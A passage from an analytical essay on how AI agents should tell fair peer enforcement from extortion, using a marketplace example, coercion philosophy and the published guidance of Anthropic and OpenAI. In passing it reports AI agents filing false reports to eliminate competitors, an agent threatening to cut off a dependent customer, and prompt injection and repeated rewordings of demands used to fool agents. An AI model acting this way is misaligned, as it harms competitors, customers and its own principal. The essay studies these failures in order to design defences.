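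The researchers also told models that misconduct would have consequences for others, such as layoffs in an engineering team or the deactivation of other AI agents. The models generally acknowledged these consequences, but their rate of harmful behaviour did not change consistently. This could matter for peer sanctions, which usually harm the agent's principal. An agent may respond to the chance that someone will inspect its own conduct but give too little weight to losses to others. To test this, researchers would need to have peers impose actual losses on a model's principal and observe how the model responds.

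An agent that ignores peer punishment can still respond to audits. But a group that relied only on audits would lose the enforcement that peers can provide where no auditor is watching.

### Punishing cooperators and enforcing bad rules

Some of what a group loses when punishment stops working was not worth having, because peers often punish agents that have done nothing wrong. Raihani and Bshary report that in some societies people punished cooperators as often, or almost as often, as defectors. Free-riders do some of this punishing, and in one experiment where groups met only once, they punished as much as cooperators did. People rarely punish cooperators when each punishment costs the punisher as much as the target, which suggests that many who punish cooperators want to get ahead of them. Ye and Steinhardt found that AI agents can also misuse enforcement, by filing false reports to remove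 their competitors.

Making agents sensitive to punishment can reduce cooperation where cooperators receive a lot of it. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, tested this with 116 students in Valencia, in a region where earlier experiments had found frequent punishment of cooperators. The students played in fixed groups for 20 rounds without punishment and 20 with it. Some groups played the usual public goods game, in which everyone benefits from the total contribution, while others played a version in which only the lowest contribution mattered.

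In the usual game, punishing cooperators undermined the effect of sanctions. When only the lowest contribution mattered, students punished less and rarely punished cooperators. Low contributors raised their contributions without retaliating, and the groups were substantially better off.

The difference is probably that low contributors in the usual game benefit from everyone else's contributions. When the lowest contribution determines the result, they gain nothing from the extra that others put in, so they have no reason to stay low if everyone else will contribute more. A sanction then helps the group coordinate on something every member wants.

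This also changes how much an unresponsive agent can harm a group. Suppose the five agents in the earlier example each receive three times the lowest contribution. If all contribute, each still gains 2. If one refuses, it gains nothing and the other four lose 1 each, so the group's total gain falls from 10 to −4, whereas in the usual game it would fall only to 8. A designer would have no reason to commit an agent to refusing in that game, but an agent that refused because of a fault and ignored its peers' attempts to correct it would do much more damage than in the usual game. A shared software pipeline in which every agent has to wait for the slowest one might work this way.

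Punishment can also make agents follow a harmful rule perfectly. In the marketplace example, compliance with either demand gains the four peers 16 a round and costs the retailer 2, so the five sellers gain 14 in total, but under the price floor customers pay for that gain.

If a simulation measured only the sellers' payoffs, both outcomes would look like equally successful cooperation, and an agent that ignored all peer punishment would look equally harmful in both cases.

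## Telling extortion from fair enforcement, and refusing only the first

To refuse the price floor but stop flooding the queue, the purchasing agent has to tell the two demands apart. The sellers' payoffs don't help, because they are the same in both cases. Three tests look at other things:

- The influence test: would the punisher act this way even if it could not influence the target?
- The no-contact test: is the target at least as well off as if the two had never dealt with each other?
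- The rule test: does the demand follow from a rule that the target's principal accepted or would accept?

The influence test checks whether the punisher has any reason to act other than winning a concession, and the rule test checks whether the target owes that concession. A "yes" suggests enforcement and a "no" suggests extortion. The no-contact test is a rough substitute where nobody has agreed on any rules.

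### Threats, offers and baselines

Philosophers have long tried to distinguish coercion from ordinary bargaining. Robert Nozick began the modern debate in 1969, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* summarises his definition. The coercer wants to stop the target from doing something, so it announces a consequence that would make doing it less attractive than not doing it. The target believes the announcement and holds back, partly to avoid the consequence.

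By Nozick's definition, coercion happens only if the target gives in, so nobody can coerce an agent that always refuses. Most later philosophers who discuss the point agree with him. But the definition doesn't help a designer much, since an agent has to classify a demand before it responds.

Threats and offers have the same form. A robber will hurt a passer-by unless she hands over her valuables, and a salesman will withhold a holiday unless she pays for it. Nozick tells them apart by comparing what happens if she refuses with a baseline, the "normal or natural or expected course of events". The robber is making a threat because refusing him leaves her worse off than this baseline, as people don't normally get hurt for keeping their valuables. Refusing the salesman only leaves her without a holiday she wouldn't normally get for free, so he is making an offer.

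"Normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. In Nozick's example, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip a beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. The purchasing agent's peers could exploit the same ambiguity by slowing its orders every day for a month, then proposing to stop in return for higher prices. If the agent took its baseline from recent history, it would see this as a generous offer.

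Nozick proposes using whichever of the two baselines the target prefers. Michael Gorr goes further and always uses the target's preferences. But people would like to receive electricity without paying for it, so under Gorr's rule an ordinary warning about an unpaid bill is a coercive threat. A retailer that would like to flood the queue without interference could likewise dismiss every complaint as coercive.

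Harry Frankfurt's "subtraction baseline" is close to the no-contact test. *Coercion* (2026), an ethics course handout, explains that on this baseline a proposal is a threat if it leaves the target worse off than if the proposer had never intervened. A merchant who raises his prices is therefore only making a poorer offer. Frankfurt makes an exception for a proposer who has the target in his power. If the target badly needs something, can't readily get it elsewhere and faces an unfair price for it, withholding it counts as a threat.

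Alan Wertheimer's account is closer to the rule test. He defines a threat as a proposal to make the target worse off than it ought to be, which usually means violating its rights. A threat is coercive only if the target has no reasonable choice but to give in. A delay that costs the retailer 3 instead of 2 probably leaves it a reasonable alternative to giving in, so Wertheimer might not call the peers' pressure coercive. Small threats still matter to a designer because peers can repeat them every round.

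### A lender, a tax collector, robbers and former trading partners

The table shows how four hard cases do on the tests.

| Case | Influence test | No-contact test | Rule test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lender will repossess a house if the borrower stops paying | Passes | Usually passes | Passes |
| A government will imprison people who don't pay their taxes | Fails, if influence on others counts | Depends on what "contact" includes | Passes if the taxes are fair |
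| Robbers demand half a harvest and could take all of it | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Peers will stop trading with an agent | Depends on their reason | Usually passes | Depends on their demand |

The lender gets some of its money back by repossessing the house, so it would repossess even if the warning had no effect on the borrower. An agent that refused to give in would lose the house. The no-contact test is less reliable. Suppose a borrower puts $40,000 of her own money and a $160,000 loan into a house, stops paying, and the lender sells the house for $150,000. She loses her $40,000 and may be worse off than if she had never met the lender. But she accepted that risk when she signed, so the rule test still gives a sensible answer.

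The influence test should ask whether the punisher would act the same way if it could influence nobody, not just if it could not influence the target. A government might imprison a tax evader who would never change, because other people would otherwise stop paying. This would pass a test that counts only influence on the target, but so would peers slowing the purchasing agent's orders to frighten onlookers. The government fails the wider test because it gains almost nothing directly from imprisoning someone, since prisons are expensive and prisoners earn little.

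Whether taxes pass the no-contact test depends on what we imagine removing. The taxpayer would be richer without the tax collector, but probably poorer without the state that runs the courts and roads. Few taxpayers ever signed an agreement to pay, so the rule test has to be based on what they would accept. Each might like to be the only person exempt, but accepting a rule means accepting it for everyone. In the five-agent public goods game, each agent gains 2 if all contribute and nothing if nobody does, so all five have reason to accept a rule that makes everyone contribute.

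The robbers pass the influence test although they are plainly in the wrong. Suppose the harvest is 100 sacks and the robbers' losses in a fight would be worth 60. Taking everything by force would leave them 40 sacks ahead, so they would attack even if they couldn't influence the farmers. They demand half because 50 sacks without a fight is better still. If their losses would be worth 110 sacks, attacking would leave them worse off, and the demand would be extortion. The farmers may not know which kind of robbers they face, and bluffing robbers have good reason to look eager to fight.

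A peer that stops trading with an agent usually leaves the agent where it would have been without that peer. Employers who fire workers for shirking do something similar, and few people would call that coercion. But peers stop trading for different reasons. A peer that stops buying the purchasing agent's surplus stock because the stock has become worthless is only looking after itself. If it instead gives up a profitable trade to force the agent's prices up, it fails the influence test.

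The no-contact test can also miss cases in which one party is trapped. Cutting off a customer that has come to depend on one supplier, as an agent threatened to do in the Andon Labs simulation, might leave the customer worse off than if the two had never met. Frankfurt's exception covers this case. David Zimmerman gives another, in which an employer prevents boats from being built on an island, then offers a pittance to someone stranded there. Zimmerman would compare the offer with what the worker could have had if the employer hadn't interfered. By that measure, peers that first persuaded other traders to shun an agent could not claim to be merely declining to deal with it.

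### Why the tests disagree

Punishment meant to deter fails the influence test even when it enforces a good rule. An agent that resisted every threat or punishment that fails this test would ignore fines for dumping waste as readily as blackmail.

The tests disagree because the influence test shows whether a reputation for refusing could prevent the harm, while the rule test shows whether the agent ought to comply anyway. The course handout describes a man at a fork in the road who will face an avalanche if he goes left. In one version the avalanche is natural, and in the other somebody on the hillside will start it. Frankfurt thinks the man is equally free in both. But a known policy of ignoring threats could prevent the avalanche only in the second version, by discouraging the person on the hillside.

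Selective unresponsiveness can combine the two answers:

- If the demand follows from a rule that the principal accepted or should accept, the agent complies, even if the punisher's only aim is to influence it.
- If no such rule supports the demand and the punisher acts only to influence someone, the agent refuses.
- If no such rule supports the demand but the punisher would act anyway, refusing has no deterrent effect, and the agent does whatever loses its principal less.

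The farmers should therefore probably hand over half the harvest to robbers who would otherwise take it all, although they owe them nothing.

Blackmail shows why the rule has to support the demand itself. Suppose a peer discovers that the purchasing agent is flooding the queue and threatens to report the agent unless it raises its prices. Mitchell Berman argues that a threat is wrongful when carrying it out would be, which makes this threat hard to condemn, since an accurate report would be legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives some instances of blackmail as counterexamples to views like Berman's. Under the rule test, the demand fails because a rule about queues does not cover prices. The agent should stop flooding the queue and keep its prices unchanged.

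### The queue and the price floor

Neither the influence test nor the no-contact test separates the purchasing agent's two cases. A peer loses 1 by slowing the agent's orders, so it would have no reason to slow them if it couldn't influence anyone, whatever its demand. In both cases, the retailer also loses 3 from the delay, which it would not have lost if the peers weren't there. Applying the no-contact test to the agent's own conduct doesn't separate the cases either, because flooding the queue and selling below the peers' prices both leave the peers worse off than if the retailer had never joined the marketplace, as competition usually does.

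The queue demand passes the remaining test, the rule test, if the marketplace's terms forbid speculative requests, because the retailer accepted that rule when it joined. The price demand fails the test if the terms set no minimum price.

Asking what the retailer *would* accept is more dangerous. Suppose all five sellers are in the same position, so each loses 2 a round by following the price floor and gains 4 from each competitor that follows it. If all five follow it, each is 4 × 4 − 2 = 14 a round better off than if none did. The retailer would then have as much reason to accept the price floor as a rule about the queue. It could even have joined a trade association whose terms included the floor. The test must therefore also cover whether customers could accept the rule, since they pay the higher prices. An agent may find that hard to judge, but the law is a partial check, because most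 countries prohibit competitors from agreeing on minimum prices.

### Two kinds of mistake

An agent that applies these tests will sometimes refuse fair enforcement and sometimes yield to extortion. If it mistakes the queue demand for extortion, each peer loses the 4 a round it would gain from a clear queue, and the retailer suffers avoidable delays. If it mistakes the price floor for a fair rule, the retailer loses 2 a round, customers pay more, and the peers learn that their method works.

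An agent can make occasional mistakes without making extortion profitable. Peers that slow the orders to win compliance gain only if the agent yields more than about one time in six, so they would not gain if it wrongly yields to one price demand in ten. By the same arithmetic, honest peers gain from enforcing the queue rule as long as the agent recognises their demands more than one time in six. Even a mediocre classifier could meet both conditions if its mistakes were random.

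The agent's mistakes won't be random, because peers choose how to present their demands. Suppose each wording of a price demand has a 5 percent chance of fooling the agent. If the peers try ten independent wordings, the chance that at least one works is about 40 percent, and they can keep using the one that does. Peers with a copy of the agent could test thousands of wordings on it.

Extortioners would present their demands as rules, because an agent that refuses only extortion yields to little else. The peers might call the price floor a market-stability policy and cite a clause number. Attacks on AI agents already work somewhat like this. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes attempts to manipulate agents through instructions hidden in outside content, such as web pages. The most effective attempts increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation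 swindlers use on people.

Peers could also disguise a demand to pass the other tests. To pass the no-contact test, a peer could grant the agent a favour, such as early access to surplus stock, and later threaten to withdraw it. To pass the influence test, it could claim that it would slow the orders anyway to save capacity. It could even arrange to benefit from slowing them anyway. If its principal signed a contract that paid it 2 whenever it slowed a price-cutter's orders, it would gain 1 from each delay however the agent responded. The influence test therefore has to cover the contract too, since the contract's only purpose is to pressure price-cutters.

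The retailer may also want its agent to mistake every fair complaint for extortion, because flooding the queue saves the retailer 2 a round if nobody punishes it. Peers can't easily tell a mistake the retailer wanted from an honest one, and if they have committed to punishing every refusal, either kind leads to a standoff.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Companies whose models run many agents have published rules on whom a model should obey. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. Under the constitution, for example, if Claude is negotiating for one person with an AI agent that represents another, it should be courteous if the agent is too, but doesn't have to follow the agent's instructions and may treat it with suspicion if it is clearly adversarial. Claude should treat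 instructions in a document or search result as information. It should also consider the interests of parties it doesn't represent, which may give it a reason to keep the queue clear even when nobody can punish it.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority, with OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from developers, then those from users. Quoted text and the output of software tools have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it. A message from a competitor's agent would usually reach the model in one of these forms. The model also shouldn't reinterpret higher-ranking rules because of moral pressure in lower-ranking text, such as a claim that thousands of people will die unless the model complies.

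These rules deal with commands, so an agent that follows them can still be sensitive to its peers' sanctions, such as slowed orders. It could ignore a message telling it to raise its prices, notice that its deliveries were late, and work out that higher prices would end the delays. If the retailer had told it to keep deliveries on time, it might then raise prices as its peers wanted while obeying only its principal.

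Anthropic generally prefers to develop a model's judgement instead of giving it strict rules, but its constitution lists situations where clear rules make the most sense, including those where a lack of firm commitments would create incentives for manipulation. Threats from competitors seem to fit that description. In *Claude's Constitutional Structure*, thezvi observes that the constitution doesn't explicitly discuss functional decision theory, which recommends never paying in the Mechanical Blackmail problem.

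The *Model Spec* also tells models not to enforce laws or morality on their own initiative, for example through vigilantism. An agent that followed this would punish a peer only when doing so served its instructions. Agents might then enforce good rules less often, because none would punish a free-rider out of principle. But the remaining punishment would be more calculated, so a credible refusal to yield would deter it more easily.

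OpenAI has since revised the *Model Spec*. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list the main changes from August 2026, which concern teenagers, false premises and the limits of a model's abilities, not pressure from other agents.

### Treating a sanction as evidence

Designers could build selective unresponsiveness in at least three ways. The comparison here rests on the marketplace example, not on experiments.

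An agent can be designed to treat a sanction as evidence that it may have broken a rule, and to give no weight to the size of the loss the sanction causes. If a peer slows orders from a retailer's purchasing agent, the agent compares its recent conduct with the marketplace's terms and its principal's instructions. It stops flooding the queue if it finds that it has been doing so. Otherwise, if it finds no breach, it carries on as before, however much the delay costs the retailer.

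This keeps most of the deterrence against extortion, because a harsher punishment has no more effect than a mild one. The peers gain from demanding a price floor only if the agent wrongly concludes that the floor is one of its rules. The designer can also safely publish the list of rules, since the best way to use it against the agent is to point out something it is actually doing wrong.

Enforcement works well against accidental breaches. An agent that floods the queue because of a fault, or because it settled on a strategy that nobody asked for, would correct itself after one delay. But if the retailer told the agent to flood the queue, the penalty changes nothing until the retailer decides that flooding isn't worth the delays.

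How much an agent can learn from a sanction depends on why its peers usually punish. Suppose the agent breaks a rule in 10 percent of rounds. If peers slow its orders in 60 percent of those rounds and 5 percent of the others, there is a 57 percent chance that a delayed agent has broken a rule. If extortion and rivalry raise the rate in the other rounds from 5 to 40 percent, the chance falls to 14 percent. Peers could exploit this by punishing at random until the agent wasted much of its time checking whether it had broken a rule, or until its designer made it stop checking.

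The agent has a worse weakness if it learns new rules from sanctions, as the agents built by Vinitsky and colleagues do. Peers that consistently punished price-cutters would teach it that cutting prices was wrong. The agent should therefore respond to sanctions by looking for breaches of rules it already has. A newcomer would then need another way to learn the marketplace's customs.

### Asking the principal

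In another design, the agent carries on as before, reports the demand to its principal and waits. OpenAI similarly advises seeking clarification about unclear instructions in a tool's output if following them could have serious side effects.

Referral to the principal helps enforcement when the principal is honest. The retailer may not know that its agent is flooding the queue, and once told, it can recognise a breach of terms it signed. It can also telephone a competitor, or ask a lawyer whether a price floor is legal.

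It does much less to deter extortion. The peers can now put pressure on the retailer instead of the agent, and the retailer loses less by complying than by refusing. Its losses also grow with each round it takes to answer. If all four peers slow the orders and the retailer takes five rounds to reply, it has already lost 60, as much as it would lose by complying for 30 rounds. To deter the peers, the retailer would have to commit in advance to refusing demands that no rule supports.

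Peers can also wear the principal down with demands. If each of the four peers sent ten a day and the retailer spent three minutes on each, it would lose two hours a day. OpenAI warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions can lead them to confirm everything automatically. A peer could hide the demand for a price floor among dozens of reasonable requests and hope the retailer approves them all. The agent could limit this by sending the retailer only the demands that cite a rule and rejecting the others itself.

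### Waiting for a neutral body

The agent could instead ignore every sanction until a neutral body, such as the marketplace's operator or an arbitrator, confirms that it has broken a rule. Immanuel Kant similarly argued that people need a state because without one, those who disagree about their rights have no judge competent to give a binding verdict, and each has to rely on their own view of what is right.

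If the body is reliable, this design deters extortion best. The peers gain nothing from slowing the orders unless the body wrongly confirms their complaint. If it does so one time in 20, then with the earlier figures a peer would get back 0.3 units for each unit it spent on punishment, so it would have no reason to try extortion.

The drawback is slower and narrower enforcement. Peers can't correct conduct that no written rule covers, however harmful it is, and they have to prove breaches they may see only in part. If the body needs five rounds to rule, a dishonest retailer can save 10 by flooding the queue in the meantime, and an order to stop would leave it with that gain. If the body confirms only half of such breaches, it has to fine the retailer more than 20 for each confirmed breach to make flooding unprofitable. The peers' own punishments would add to the retailer's losses, but peers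 might stop punishing an agent that never responds to punishment.

The body also becomes the obvious target for anyone who wants to change the agent's conduct. Competitors can file false reports, though scoring reporters for reliability can make these less effective. They can also try to change the rules. If the four peers persuaded the marketplace to adopt their price floor, a sanction for undercutting it would pass the check, and every agent with this design would comply. The marketplace operator might be easy to persuade, since an operator that takes a percentage of each sale may earn more when prices are higher. Someone outside the marketplace, such as a competition regulator, therefore needs to oversee its rules.

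### Combining the designs

The retailer could use each design where its weaknesses matter least. After any sanction, the agent would check its conduct against the published rules and correct obvious breaches at once, so the queue would clear without a ruling. It would refuse demands that no rule supports. If a demand cited a rule the agent didn't recognise, the agent would refer the demand to the retailer, and if complying would be hard to reverse, it would wait for the marketplace to decide.

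A peer that wanted the price floor would then have to mislead the agent, persuade the retailer or win over the marketplace, and longer delays would help only with persuading the retailer. Honest peers would have more trouble stopping harmful conduct that nobody has yet forbidden. Suppose the agent found a way to slow everyone's orders without making any speculative requests. It would check its conduct and find no breach, the marketplace would have no rule to apply, and the peers would have to put up with the delays until the retailer stepped in or the marketplace changed its terms.
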